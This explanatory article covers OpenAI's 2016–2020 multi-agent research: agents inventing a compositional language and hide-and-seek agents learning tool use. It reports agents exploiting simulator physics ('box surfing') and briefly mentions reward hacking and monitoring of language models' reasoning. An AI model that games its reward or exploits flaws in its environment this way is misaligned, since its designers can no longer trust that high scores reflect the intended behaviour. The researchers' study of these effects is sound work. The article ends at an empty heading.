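# OpenAI's multi-agent research group: Igor Mordatch, Bowen Baker and emergent behavior

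## Who were the researchers, and where did they go?

From 2016 to about 2020, a small group at OpenAI, the San Francisco laboratory that later released ChatGPT, studied what happens when several simulated agents learn in the same world. Igor Mordatch, a specialist in computer animation and robot movement, led the group. Bowen Baker, its other well-known member, came from OpenAI's robotics team. They were interested in emergent behavior, which is behavior that the designers neither programmed nor directly rewarded. In 2017, Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that cooperating agents had invented a simple language. In 2019, Baker, Mordatch and five colleagues reported that agents playing hide-and-seek had learned to use boxes and ramps as tools.

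### How such agents learn

In this field, an agent is a program that observes an environment and chooses actions in it. The environment can be a board game or a real robot's surroundings, but in most of the group's work it was a simulated space containing other agents.

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, without showing it the right action. The agent receives a number, called the reward, as it acts, and training makes actions followed by more reward more likely. In hide-and-seek, for example, the hiders receive +1 when all of them are out of sight and -1 when a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite.

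Training changes the policy, the learned rule that turns an agent's observations into actions. Here the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters (1.6 million in the standard hide-and-seek model). For an observation o, the network assigns a probability π(a | o) to each available action a. Training increases the expected sum of future rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is slightly below 1, so distant rewards count for less. An episode is one complete run of the environment, such as a single game of hide-and-seek, which lasts 240 time steps. Learning is slow by human standards, and the hide-and-seek agents played hundreds of millions of episodes.

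In self-play, an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) points out that this keeps the opponent at a suitable level, since a beginner plays a beginner and every improvement on one side makes the task harder for the other. The method was already old. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* (November 2019) traces it to Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program at IBM, which rivaled the best human players after more than a million games against itself. DeepMind later used self-play for Go. Mordatch told Quanta that he found it hard to imagine a Go program starting to solve real-world tasks, and the group therefore preferred simulated physical worlds with objects in them.

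### From animation to OpenAI

Mordatch began in computer graphics. His earliest papers listed in dblp, a computer science bibliography, are about navigating 3D scenes on a screen. One, from 2008, introduced the ViewCube, an orientation indicator for 3D software. By 2010 he was working on animated characters that walk using simulated physics. He earned his doctorate at the University of Washington, where he worked with Emo Todorov and Zoran Popović. His 2015 thesis was titled *Automated Discovery and Learning of Complex Movement Behaviors*.

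Mordatch then took a postdoctoral position with Abbeel at Berkeley. His main project there was Darwin, a humanoid robot whose neural networks worked out a movement in advance and then adjusted it to real conditions, according to *UW CSE Ph.D. alum Igor Mordatch and his “robot toddler”* (University of Washington, 2015). At the time, programming a robot to pick up and carry a heavy object took many hours of careful work. Mordatch's alternative was to give the robot an end goal and an algorithm for finding its own way there, according to *UW CSE alum Igor Mordatch aims to teach robots to learn* (University of Washington, 2015). In the multi-agent experiments, the researcher likewise states the goal and the algorithm finds the behavior. The experiments also kept some of the same software, since hide-and-seek runs on MuJoCo, a physics simulator that Todorov and colleagues published in 2012.

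In 2016, OpenAI announced that Mordatch was among the people joining "for a more limited period of time". He was due to join the faculty of Carnegie Mellon University in September 2017, but he was still at OpenAI when Baker moved to the multi-agent team to work with him, in 2018 or later. His next known employer was Google. He appears never to have taken up the Carnegie Mellon post, though neither he nor the university seems to have explained publicly what happened.

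### The smaller papers

The group's membership changed, and Mordatch wrote most of its papers with different co-authors. In October 2016, he and Jon Gauthier published *A Paradigm for Situated and Goal-Driven Language Learning*, a short position paper. They argued that a program understands language to the extent that it can use language to get things done in its environment, and that imitating a fixed collection of text would not count as understanding. The experiment on invented language, published five months later, put a version of that idea into practice.

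In *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017), Ryan Lowe, Yi Wu and colleagues, including Abbeel and Mordatch, addressed a problem that arises when several agents learn at once. Each agent's environment keeps changing because the other agents are changing their behavior too. The researchers added a second network to each agent, a critic, which estimates future reward. During training, the critic has information about all the agents. The policy, which chooses actions, receives only its own agent's observations, so the agents can act independently once training is over. Baker and colleagues used a similar arrangement two years later, with a critic that had information about the whole hide-and-seek arena.

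The closest predecessor of hide-and-seek was *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2018), by Trapit Bansal, Mordatch and three others, including OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. They had simulated bodies compete in a three-dimensional physics environment at games such as sumo wrestling and shooting at a soccer goal. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2018), Jakob Foerster and colleagues, again with Abbeel and Mordatch, showed that an agent can do better if it accounts for how its own behavior affects what its opponent learns next. Neural MMO, a game environment for very large numbers of agents that Mordatch built with Joseph Suarez, Yilun Du and Phillip Isola, followed in March 2019.

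Mordatch worked on more than multi-agent learning, even in these years. Several of his papers from 2018 and 2019 are about energy-based models, neural networks that score how well a configuration fits the data. In others he returned to planning and control.

### Baker and the hide-and-seek team

Baker studied electrical engineering, computer science and physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His master's thesis used a reinforcement learning agent, MetaQNN, to design image-recognition networks layer by layer, a task engineers normally do by hand. He joined OpenAI in late 2017, first as an intern and then as a research scientist on the robotics team, which was training a mechanical hand to turn objects in its fingers. The team trained the hand's policy in simulation and randomized physical properties such as friction so that the policy would also work on the real hand.

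According to his website, Baker spent about a year in robotics and then moved to the multi-agent team to work closely with Mordatch. Much of what he had learned applied to hide-and-seek, which used the same large-scale training system as the robot hand and also depended on randomizing the simulated world. OpenAI had built that system for its Dota 2 video game agents.

The hide-and-seek paper includes an unusually specific note on what its seven authors contributed. Baker, Mordatch and Bob McGrew, who had also co-authored the robot-hand paper, conceived the project and guided it throughout. Baker built the first environment, the infrastructure and the models, and obtained the first results in which one skill followed another. Ingmar Kanitscheider obtained the first results of tool use, devised the statistics that track the agents' behavior and built the final environment with Baker.

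Todor Markov and Yi Wu did most of the testing of what the agents had learned. Markov wrote the object-handling test tasks and prepared the code for release, while Wu wrote the navigation tasks and ran the comparisons with agents trained through curiosity instead of competition. Glenn Powell helped design the final environment and made the renderings and the video that introduced most people to the project. Mordatch helped conceive the project and provided "research supervision and team leadership". The note supports the practice of naming Baker first, but tool use, the discovery that made the paper famous, first appeared in Kanitscheider's runs.

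When Baker and colleagues released the paper in September 2019, they listed Mordatch's affiliation as Google Brain, then one of Google's two main AI research groups, and stated in a footnote that he had done the work at OpenAI. So he must have moved to Google between Baker's arrival on the team, probably in late 2018, and September 2019. He does not appear to have given a reason.

Baker stayed at OpenAI and in 2020 published another multi-agent paper, *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*. It addresses a weakness of earlier experiments like hide-and-seek, where the teams are fixed and one team's gain is the other's loss, whereas people often have to decide whom to cooperate with. Agents that learn only to serve themselves usually do badly in such social dilemmas. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the standard example, each player gains by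 betraying the other in any one round, but both do better over time if they cooperate. Baker again used randomization. During training, he varied how much each agent's reward depended on the others' rewards and left the agents uncertain about these ties. He reports that the agents learned to return favors, respond to one another's reputations and form teams, which raised overall welfare. Unlike hide-and-seek, this experiment changed what the agents were rewarded for during training, so the cooperation emerged among agents with partly social motives.

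### Mordatch at Google

Two lines of Mordatch's later work continue the multi-agent research. One is Melting Pot, a set of test games for agents that have learned in groups, which he published in 2021 with Joel Leibo of DeepMind and others. It measures how well agents cope with partners and rivals they did not meet in training. Self-play does not test this, because each agent meets only versions of itself. Baker and colleagues had earlier cited a 2019 paper of Leibo's for the term "autocurriculum", the sequence of ever harder tasks that competing agents create for one another. An enlarged version, Melting Pot 2.0, followed in 2022.

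The other line of research used language models instead of small trained networks. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), Yilun Du, Mordatch and colleagues had several copies of a language model answer the same question separately. Each copy then read the others' answers and revised its own, for a few rounds, until the group settled on a common answer. Unlike the agents in the earlier experiments, the debating models did not learn during the exchange. A 2025 follow-up, *Multiagent Finetuning*, added learning by training copies of a model further on what they had produced together.

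These are a small part of Mordatch's output. Most of his later papers listed on dblp are about other subjects, mainly robots and language models. They include large collaborations such as RT-2, a Google model that turns images and instructions into robot actions. His current position is uncertain. The latest of these papers is from September 2025, and dblp does not record employers.

### The team after Mordatch

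Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who had helped to found Uber's AI laboratory, took over OpenAI's multi-agent team in January 2020 and brought his own research agenda. He argued that the fastest route to artificial general intelligence might be what he called an AI-generating algorithm, a system that searches for better network designs, improves its own learning methods and keeps inventing new training challenges for itself. The last of these resembles hide-and-seek, where the opponents supplied the new challenges. An OpenAI spokesperson told VentureBeat, for *OpenAI's Jeff Clune on deep learning's Achilles' heel*, that the team would work on this agenda as well as on interacting agents. When a journalist spoke to Clune a few weeks after the move, he was happy to discuss his past work but unwilling to discuss what the new team was doing, according to the article that appears as the University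 of British Columbia's *Getting AI to create itself* (2021).

The team's best-known later result had little to do with multiple agents. In *Video PreTraining* (2022), Baker, Clune and seven colleagues trained a model to act by having it watch unlabeled videos from the internet. Clune's CV lists him as a research team leader at OpenAI from 2020 to 2022. Baker still described himself as a member of the Multi-Agent Team around the end of 2020, and OpenAI seems never to have announced that the team had ended or changed its name. Most likely, the team moved away from multi-agent research before either happened. Baker later turned to monitoring the written reasoning of language models.

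OpenAI has since had another multi-agent team, which appears to share only the name. In autumn 2024, The Decoder reported in *What comes after o1* that the company was recruiting for a new group to improve the reasoning of language models. It was led by Noam Brown, who was known for building AI systems that play poker and Diplomacy, partly at Facebook's AI laboratory. In June 2025, Brown said on the Latent Space podcast episode *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* that the name was "a misnomer", since the team also worked on getting single models to think for much longer, and that its approach differed greatly from earlier multi-agent research.

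Brown believes that billions of AI systems, cooperating and competing over a long time, could build something like a civilization, and Mordatch's group also expected competition to produce abilities that nobody had designed. But Brown doubts that self-play is the way to get there. He argues that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play leads toward a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. Hide-and-seek is close to such a game, with teams in place of players. Outside such games there is no such guarantee, and Brown expects self-play to produce strange behavior in a field like mathematics.

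## How did agents invent a language in 2017?

In *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, first released in March 2017, Mordatch and Abbeel (2018) asked whether agents would develop a language if they needed one to reach their goals. The agents had no examples of human language to copy. Mordatch and Abbeel wanted the language to be grounded, meaning that its words referred to things the agents perceived or did, and compositional, meaning that agents could build many meanings by combining a few reusable words. A holistic language, by contrast, has a separate word for every complete message.

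### The world and its goals

The agents were colored points that moved on a flat surface with a few colored landmarks. At every time step, an agent could move, direct its gaze, and either stay silent or send all the other agents one symbol from a vocabulary of up to 20. The symbols had no built-in meaning. The researchers added labels such as GOTO and RED once they could tell how the agents used each symbol.

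Each agent had a private goal with three parts: an action (go to, look at or do nothing), a location, and the agent that should perform the action, which could be another agent. The agents shared one reward, the sum of their individual rewards, so each gained as much from another's success as from its own. They all ran copies of the same neural network.

Suppose the green agent's goal is for the blue agent to go to the red landmark. The green agent cannot send coordinates, because the channel carries only symbols. Coordinates would not help anyway, since each agent measures positions from its own location, in its own randomly rotated frame. But the goal always lies on a landmark, and both agents can observe the landmarks. The green agent therefore has to identify the landmark at the goal and send a symbol for it, and the blue agent has to respond to that symbol by going there. The researchers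 did not tell the network that goals lie on landmarks, or which symbol to use for red.

### Training through the simulation

Reinforcement learning usually uses samples to estimate which actions led to more reward. This is difficult when the actions are words, because a word sent early in an episode increases reward only after another agent has received it and moved, so estimates of its value are very noisy.

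Mordatch and Abbeel had built the simulation themselves, so they made every step of it differentiable, which let them calculate how a small change in one quantity would affect everything that followed. This included the agents' movements, memories, messages and collisions, though the collisions required some smoothing. They could then work backward through a whole episode to find dR/dθ, the rate at which the total reward R changes with the network's parameters θ. Each update used a fresh batch of 1,024 random worlds.

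If the blue agent goes to the wrong landmark, this calculation traces the error from the agent's final position back through its movements to the symbol it received. It then continues into the part of the network that chose the symbol, producing an exact correction for the speaker.

Discrete symbols are an obstacle to this method, because there is nothing halfway between one symbol and the next and so no small change to measure. Mordatch and Abbeel used a technique called Gumbel-Softmax, which other researchers had published in 2016. For each symbol k, the network produces a log-probability, log p_k, and the technique adds a random number ε_k from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution. If the agent simply sent the symbol with the highest total, it would choose each symbol with exactly its intended probability. Gumbel-Softmax replaces that abrupt choice with a blend of all the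 symbols, in which symbol k has the weight

G_k = exp((log p_k + ε_k)/τ) / Σ_j exp((log p_j + ε_j)/τ)

The temperature τ controls how closely the blend resembles a single symbol. With τ = 1, the value used in all the experiments, three symbols with totals of 2, 0 and −1 receive weights of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. A slight change in the network's output now changes the weights slightly, so the correction can pass through the message. The agents exchanged blends only during training and had to send single symbols in the tests.

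### A reward for popular words

Nothing described so far favors a compositional language over a holistic one. A very small vocabulary might have forced the agents to combine words, but when Mordatch and Abbeel lowered the limit, training got stuck with symbols that conflated different concepts. They kept the limit at 20 and added a reward for using words that were already popular, an idea they took from a model of word survival by Martin Nowak and two colleagues (2000). Each use of a symbol c_k adds log p(c_k) to the reward, where

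p(c_k) = n_k / (α + n − 1)

Here n_k is the number of times agents have used that symbol, n is the total for all symbols, and α is a constant related to the chance of a new word appearing. Suppose that α = 1 and the agents have used one symbol 90 times and another 10 times. Agents earn log 0.9, or about −0.11, for each use of the popular symbol and log 0.1, or about −2.30, for each use of the rare one. At these rates, the 100 uses add up to about −32.5. If the agents had used the popular symbol every time, the total would have been 0.

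This reward alone would lead to a language with one word. But agents that use the same word for red and blue send one another to the wrong places. Combining words lets them give distinct instructions with a small vocabulary. In the paper's largest setting, with three agents, three actions and three landmarks, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible instructions. A holistic language, with a separate word for each instruction, needs 27 words, but a compositional language needs only 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. The advantage shrinks quickly in simpler worlds. With two actions, three landmarks and no need to name the recipient, a compositional language needs five words and a holistic one needs six.

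### What the agents did

The language helped the agents do their tasks. In tests, agents that could communicate earned an average reward of −0.392, against −0.920 for agents that could not (closer to zero is better). Without communication, the best strategy the agents found was to gather at the midpoint of all the landmarks. The communicating agents had scored −0.332 in training, so switching from blends of symbols to single symbols in tests lowered their reward only slightly.

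With two agents, symbols formed for each landmark color and each type of action. The agents typically sent GOTO first, because the listener could then start toward the middle of the landmarks and turn toward the right one when the color arrived. In worlds with more agents, three new symbols appeared as names for the agents, separate from the words for landmarks of the same colors. A typical message was GOTO, RED, BLUE-AGENT. Word order was no longer fixed in these worlds, and each word contributed its meaning independently. Mordatch and Abbeel describe the language as having a syntax, though a very minimal one.

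The agents also left out what was clear from context. If a world had only one landmark or one possible action, the agents developed no word for it. An agent whose goal concerned only itself had no need to announce that goal.

Mordatch and Abbeel then placed the trained agents in situations that had not occurred in training. When two agents had the same color, both obeyed instructions meant for that color. An agent that received two conflicting instructions did something in between. Agents ignored extra landmarks in unfamiliar colors, and when several landmarks shared the color in the message, the recipient went to the midpoint between them, which could leave it at none of them. Mordatch and Abbeel give no success rates for these behaviors, so it is hard to know how reliable they were.

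In the last set of experiments, the researchers stopped the agents from using symbols. If agents could see where others were looking, the sender pointed to the landmark by gazing at it, and the recipient went there. If they could see only positions, the sender guided the recipient by walking to the landmark, although it received no direct reward for going. If the recipient could neither see nor hear the sender, the sender pushed the recipient to the landmark.

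### Three languages the researchers did not want

*Learning to communicate* (2017), OpenAI's blog post announcing the work, describes three kinds of language that the agents invented before the published one. It also describes what the researchers changed after rejecting each.

In the first, agents repeated a single symbol with silences in between, like Morse code. This code was hard to decipher, and its parts had no meanings of their own. The researchers added a small penalty for every symbol sent and a preference for finishing the task quickly. This discouraged long sequences, and the agents developed a larger vocabulary.

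Agents with large vocabularies then went to the other extreme and used one word for a whole sentence, such as "red agent, go to blue landmark". This worked for the agents, but the number of words needed grows exponentially with sentence length, and OpenAI wanted a language that people could interpret. It therefore rewarded agents for using popular words.

In the third language, the agents named landmarks by position, such as "top-most" or "left-most", instead of by color. OpenAI called this "very inventive" but worried that such words would fail if the layout of the world changed. The researchers gave each agent its own randomly rotated view, so the agents had no common "top" or "left" and named landmarks by color instead.

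### How much of the language emerged?

All three rejected languages were grounded and good enough for the agents' purposes, but the researchers wanted something closer to human language, so they made each one less rewarding or impossible. Two other design choices also encouraged a more human-like language. The goals were already divided into an action, a location and an agent, which are also the three kinds of words that formed. The agents also received an extra reward for predicting one another's goals at the end of an episode. Mordatch and Abbeel added this reward to keep training from getting stuck, and they acknowledge that it encourages messages that convey goals clearly. This fits poorly with their statement that the agents had no explicit goals for language use.

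The designers did not specify which symbol would mean red, when to leave a word out, or why GOTO should come first. The pointing and guiding are perhaps the paper's best examples of emergent behavior, because no reward favored them over other ways of getting the recipient to the landmark. The compositional structure emerged in a weaker sense, because training found it only after the researchers had made it the best solution available.

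Later experiments support this reading. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (June 2017), Kottur, Moura and colleagues trained pairs of agents on a question-and-answer game. One agent saw an object with a color, a shape and a style, each with four possible values. The other had to find out two of these properties in two rounds of single-word questions and answers. The pairs always learned to play perfectly on the training objects, so their success on new combinations of familiar properties is the more useful measure.

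When Kottur and colleagues gave each agent 64 words, the answering agent mostly ignored the questions and used a private code for each object, and the pair got 25.6% of the new cases right. The researchers then allowed three words for questions, one for each property, and 12 for answers, one for each value. The agents found another code and got only 38.5% right, although this vocabulary seems well suited to a compositional language. Words acquired consistent meanings only when the researchers cut the answers to four words and erased the answering agent's memory between rounds, and the pair then got 74.4% right.

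Cogswell, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission*, pointed out that these figures were reported without any measure of variation between runs. They used a harder version of the test and a different kind of pressure, regularly replacing some agents with untrained ones so that a language survived only if newcomers could learn it. In the best case, replacing agents raised success on new combinations from 13% to 46%. Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2026), in *CtD*, obtained perfect scores on several datasets by training agents in two stages. The agents first learned single concepts, for example by describing what a blue circle and a blue square have in common, and then learned to combine them. The researchers argue that discrete symbols are not enough to produce a compositional language.

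A small vocabulary does not reliably solve the problem either. In *Infinite use of finite means*, Hazra, Dixit and Sen (2020) found that the listener could start ignoring the speaker altogether when there was much to express and few symbols to do it with. Mordatch and Abbeel had similar trouble with a lower vocabulary limit.

The training method was also a large part of the design. Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, note that communication in nature did not develop through a differentiable channel, where corrections pass directly from listener to speaker. When agents learn separately, they often fail to use the channel at all. This matters for anyone who hopes, as Mordatch and Abbeel did, to learn about the origins of human language from such experiments.

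In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of much of the field and offer an alternative in which each agent has its own network and learns only from what it observes, partly by imitating the words others use. Whole populations still converged on shared words. But each message in their game is a single word, so the experiment doesn't test whether separate learners would combine words.

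### Can a model learn language from text?

Mordatch and Abbeel presented their approach as an alternative to learning from text. They acknowledged that learning statistical patterns from large collections of text had greatly improved machine translation and question answering, but they thought this was not enough for agents to interact intelligently with people, because a system that imitates language does not learn why language exists. In a post about the work, OpenAI went further and proposed that "true language understanding" would come from agents that learn words together with their effects on the world. OpenAI compared language models without grounding to the person in John Searle's Chinese Room, who produces sensible answers in Chinese by looking up symbols without knowing what they mean.

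This has turned out to be a poor practical forecast. Models trained largely on text, without first inventing a language, now hold long conversations, write software and carry out tasks for people. Mordatch and Abbeel did not expect imitation to lead to this kind of productive cooperation.

The concern about perception is better supported. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues gave 18 recent models 544 questions that most people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects. Extra reasoning hardly helped with these. When the researchers reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its consistency score fell by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following questions but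 by only 3.1 points on visual ones. People, unlike the models, did best on the visual questions. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, attributes 53% of the failures of 24 models to perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning.

Some of this reflects how the tests were made, since Kelly and colleagues chose questions that some model had already failed, and 58% of the questions include an image. Misreading an image is also different from not knowing what words mean. A model that miscounts the keys on a ring may still use the word "key" correctly.

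Current models are not a clean test of the 2017 claim, because they learn from images and reinforcement learning as well as text. Rewarding a model for completing tasks is close to what Gauthier and Mordatch recommended in their 2016 position paper. A supporter of grounding can credit these additions for much of what the models can do. But the evidence does count against the stronger idea that learning from text was the wrong place to start.

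### Translating invented languages

OpenAI ended its post by warning that as invented languages became more complex, making them interpretable by humans would become challenging. In the 2017 experiment, the researchers could label the symbols by hand because there were at most 20 and each had a fairly stable meaning, but that would not work for a rich language.

In June 2017, The Atlantic reported that negotiating bots at Facebook's AI laboratory had drifted into a non-human language. The linguistics blog Language Log used one bot's line as the title of a post, *balls have zero to me to me to me to me*. Unlike OpenAI's agents, these bots had started from human English, but training them to negotiate successfully gave them no incentive to keep using it.

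OpenAI planned a project to translate between the agents' language and English. Ryan Lowe and Mordatch intended to have the agents communicate with English-speaking agents, which would connect the two languages automatically, and to collaborate with researchers at Berkeley. The project does not seem to have led to its own publication, but two related papers show what this translation would involve.

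The first, *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017), came from Berkeley in April 2017. Andreas, Dragan and Klein had no bilingual texts to learn from, so they treated an agent's message and an English phrase as having the same meaning if both would lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. Their method requires records of people playing the same game as the agents. It chooses the English phrase for which the two sets of beliefs differ least, on average, in the situations where the agent would use the message.

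Andreas and colleagues chose to match beliefs instead of actions. They imagined a language that distinguishes only between shapes with few sides and shapes with many, and a listener who must pull a lever according to the shape's size. Translating "hexagon" as "few" might make the listener pull the right lever, but the translation would be false. A translator that aims only at success in the task can therefore mislead the people who rely on it to understand the agents. The researchers also proved that, in a simplified game, matching beliefs limits how much reward the players can lose.

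Lowe returned to the question with colleagues at Facebook and the Montreal institute Mila, and they thanked Mordatch for discussions in their paper. *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication* (Lowe, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of training agents to speak a given human or human-like language. The agents could invent a language first and then learn the target language from examples, or they could start with the examples and then practice with each other. Starting with the examples worked better. An invented language tends to assign words in ways that conflict with the target, which the agents must then unlearn. Even when the researchers started agents with invented languages that had exactly the right structure, the agents needed three times as many examples to reach 95% accuracy in a simple object-description game.

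This result undercuts the 2017 plan, at least if its purpose was to produce agents that speak English. Developers now train language models in the order that Lowe and colleagues favored, first on human text and then on tasks. But this order does not prevent drift. In a game where agents described images in English, Lowe and colleagues found that most rounds of practice between agents made their English worse until they went back to training on human examples.

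## How did hide-and-seek agents learn to use tools?

Mordatch and Abbeel had used rewards and goals to encourage much of the structure in their agents' language. Baker and colleagues specified less. They rewarded agents for hiding or for finding hiders, put boxes and ramps in the arena, and relied on competition to give the agents a reason to use them.

### The game

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a square arena with fixed walls and rooms, as well as movable boxes and ramps. Some boxes are long enough to serve as walls. An agent can move, drag an object that is in front of it, and lock an object in place, after which only its own team can unlock it. The seekers cannot move for the first 96 of the 240 time steps, which gives the hiders time to run away or rearrange the arena. No agent receives a reward during this preparation phase.

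In each of the remaining 144 steps, every member of a team receives the same +1 or −1, so a hider can earn at most 144 in an episode. If any hider is exposed, the whole team receives −1 for that step. The only other part of the reward is a penalty for going too far outside the play area. A hider inside a fort therefore earns no more than one that happens to be standing behind a wall.

Each agent receives numbers, not images, that describe the objects and other agents in front of it and in its line of sight. It also has a memory of earlier steps.

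### Training by self-play

Hiders and seekers ran copies of the same policy. Baker and colleagues trained it with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that OpenAI researchers had published in 2017. PPO updates a policy using its recent experience but limits how far each batch can change the policy.

For an action a that an agent took after observation o, let r = π_new(a | o) / π_old(a | o), the new probability of that action divided by the old one. Let A be the advantage, the amount by which the reward that followed exceeded expectations. Training adjusts the network to increase the average of

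min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where "clip" keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is typically 0.2. Suppose a hider drags a box into a doorway, an action to which its policy gave a probability of 0.10, and does better than expected. Raising the probability to 0.12 improves the result of the formula, but raising it further brings no additional gain until the agents have gathered new experience.

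The expectations come from the critic, called the value network, which helps separate the effect of a good action from luck. If the seekers were at the far end of the arena, the hider would have stayed hidden anyway, so the box made little difference. The hider cannot see the seekers here, but the value network has information about the whole arena, so its expectations can reflect their position.

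### Six stages

| Stage | Who adapts | New strategy | Total episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chasing | Both teams | Seekers chase and hiders run away | Early training |
| 2. Forts | Hiders | Block openings with boxes and lock them | 25 million |
| 3. Ramps | Seekers | Climb a ramp to get over the walls | 100 million |
| 4. Ramp defense | Hiders | Move the ramps out of the way and lock them | 110 million |
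| 5. Box surfing | Seekers | Ride on top of a box to the fort | 380 million |
| 6. Surf defense | Hiders | Lock the boxes before the seekers can use them | About 458 million |

Baker and colleagues give no count for the last stage, and the figure of 458 million comes from Quanta Magazine. The reward is a poor measure of this progress because it barely changes if both teams improve equally. The researchers therefore also tracked how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked, and these statistics shifted as each new strategy appeared.

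Running away works only while the seekers are clumsy. Once the seekers chase well, they soon spot a hider in the open, so hiders do better with a solid object between them and the seekers. The preparation phase gives the hiders time to put one in place, and the locks keep the seekers from moving it.

Seekers lose a point at every step while the hiders are sealed in a fort, however well they run. The ramps had been in the arena from the beginning, but they were of little use while seekers could reach the hiders on foot. Once the hiders were sealed in, seekers used ramps to get into the fort. The hiders learned to respond in only 10 million more episodes, probably because they already knew how to move and lock objects. They pushed the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there, or took them into the fort.

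The researchers expected the progression to end at this point, but after about 270 million more episodes, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, which they could still climb. They walked up the ramp, stepped onto the box and rode it to the fort, where they were high enough to see over the walls. This probably took so long because a seeker gains little from bringing a box to a ramp until it can also climb onto the box and steer it.

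Surfing was possible because the team had designed the simulation to move agents by applying an outside force to their bodies, whether or not they were touching the ground. When an agent on top of a box grabbed it, this force moved them both. A real person standing on a crate cannot slide it along by pulling at it, because their feet push back on the crate just as hard. The hiders responded by locking the boxes during the preparation phase, so that the seekers had nothing to ride.

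*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes surfing as exploiting a simulator bug, and contrasts it with the human-like strategies that the designers wanted. Clune, a co-author, later led OpenAI's multi-agent team. Baker and colleagues also list surfing among the small inaccuracies that their agents exploited. "Bug" may be too strong, since the simulator applied the forces as the team had instructed. But the objection still affects the count of six stages, because surf defense only counters surfing. With more realistic movement, the progression would probably have stopped at stage four. According to Quanta, none of the first four strategies surprised the team.

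### What the result depended on

Baker and colleagues separately measured how much training it took to reach stage four. Their default model needed 132.3 million episodes, or about 31.7 billion time steps, and 34 hours of training. That is more episodes than the 110 million in their account of the six stages, so the numbers in the table are only approximate.

Training depended heavily on batch size. The default batch was 64,000 short sequences of play, each ten steps long. Halving the batch size made training slower but barely changed the number of episodes required. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000, the agents never reached stage four within the number of episodes the team allowed, according to OpenAI's post. Useful events such as a successful climb are rare at first, so a small batch may contain too few of them to stand out from chance.

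The agents also needed a varied world. In the full version of the game, Baker and colleagues randomized the team sizes, the rooms, and the number and shapes of the boxes. When they reduced this variation, fewer stages appeared, sometimes only two. Some hiders then learned the simpler trick of running away with a box as a movable shield.

When the researchers limited the value network to what an agent could observe, progress stalled at stage three. Giving each agent its own locks instead of locks shared by the team, or changing the minimum number of long boxes, could greatly increase the number of episodes required. Training a separate policy for each agent took longer but still produced all six stages.

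In their abstract, Baker and colleagues attribute the result to competition, a simple objective and standard algorithms at scale. Those factors mattered, but the simple objective was enough only in a carefully designed world, where each strategy had a counterstrategy that the agents could find.

### Competition or curiosity?

Intrinsic motivation, which rewards agents for novelty, is another way to make them explore without rewarding particular skills. In the version OpenAI used as its main comparison, the agent counts its visits to each state of the world and earns a larger reward for states it has visited less often. The reward is commonly proportional to 1/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of visits to state s, so the hundredth visit earns a tenth as much as the first.

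The outcome depends on what the researchers include in the state. In OpenAI's first comparison, the state contained only the positions of the boxes, so an agent could earn reward only by moving boxes to new places. The agents moved them, but in a seemingly undirected way. When the state included everything the hide-and-seek agents observed, the agents could reach a new state in many more ways and had fewer meaningful interactions with the objects.

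OpenAI concluded that competition would be the more scalable way to produce "human-relevant skills" as environments grew. Its comparison supports this for the novelty rewards it tested, but judging skills by their relevance to humans favored hide-and-seek. A game about hiding gives agents a reason to build shelters, which look purposeful to a human observer. An agent rewarded for novelty has no reason to prefer a shelter to any other unfamiliar arrangement of boxes.

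Some researchers still support the broader argument for competition. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) presents autocurricula as a scalable way to search a large space of strategies, because each agent's improvement forces the others to adapt. Designers can instead reward intermediate steps by hand, but this can make the strategies less original and encourage reward hacking.

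### Did the skills transfer?

Baker and colleagues also tested whether the agents had learned anything useful outside the game. They trained the hide-and-seek policy further on five new tasks and compared it with a policy trained from scratch and one first trained to seek novelty.

- **Object counting:** an agent that could not move had to predict how many objects had gone left and how many right.
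- **Lock and return:** the agent had to find a box, lock it and go back to where it had started.
- **Sequential lock:** the agent had to lock four boxes in an order that it was not told.
- **Blueprint construction:** the agent had to place boxes on marked sites.
- **Shelter construction:** the agent had to build a shelter around a fixed cylinder.

Hide-and-seek training helped slightly on lock and return, sequential lock and blueprint construction. The hide-and-seek policy did slightly worse on object counting than the one trained on novelty. On shelter construction, it reached the same final reward as the policy trained from scratch but learned a little more slowly.

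The last result is the strongest evidence against a broad reading of the experiment. The agents could build forts in hide-and-seek, but this did not help them learn to enclose a cylinder. OpenAI acknowledged that the agents had the skill but could not use it in other contexts with only a little further training. Baker and colleagues suspected that the network's skills were too entangled to reuse separately. They conjectured that the gains on three tasks came from reusing a general way of representing objects and positions rather than skills such as building.

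### What the critics said

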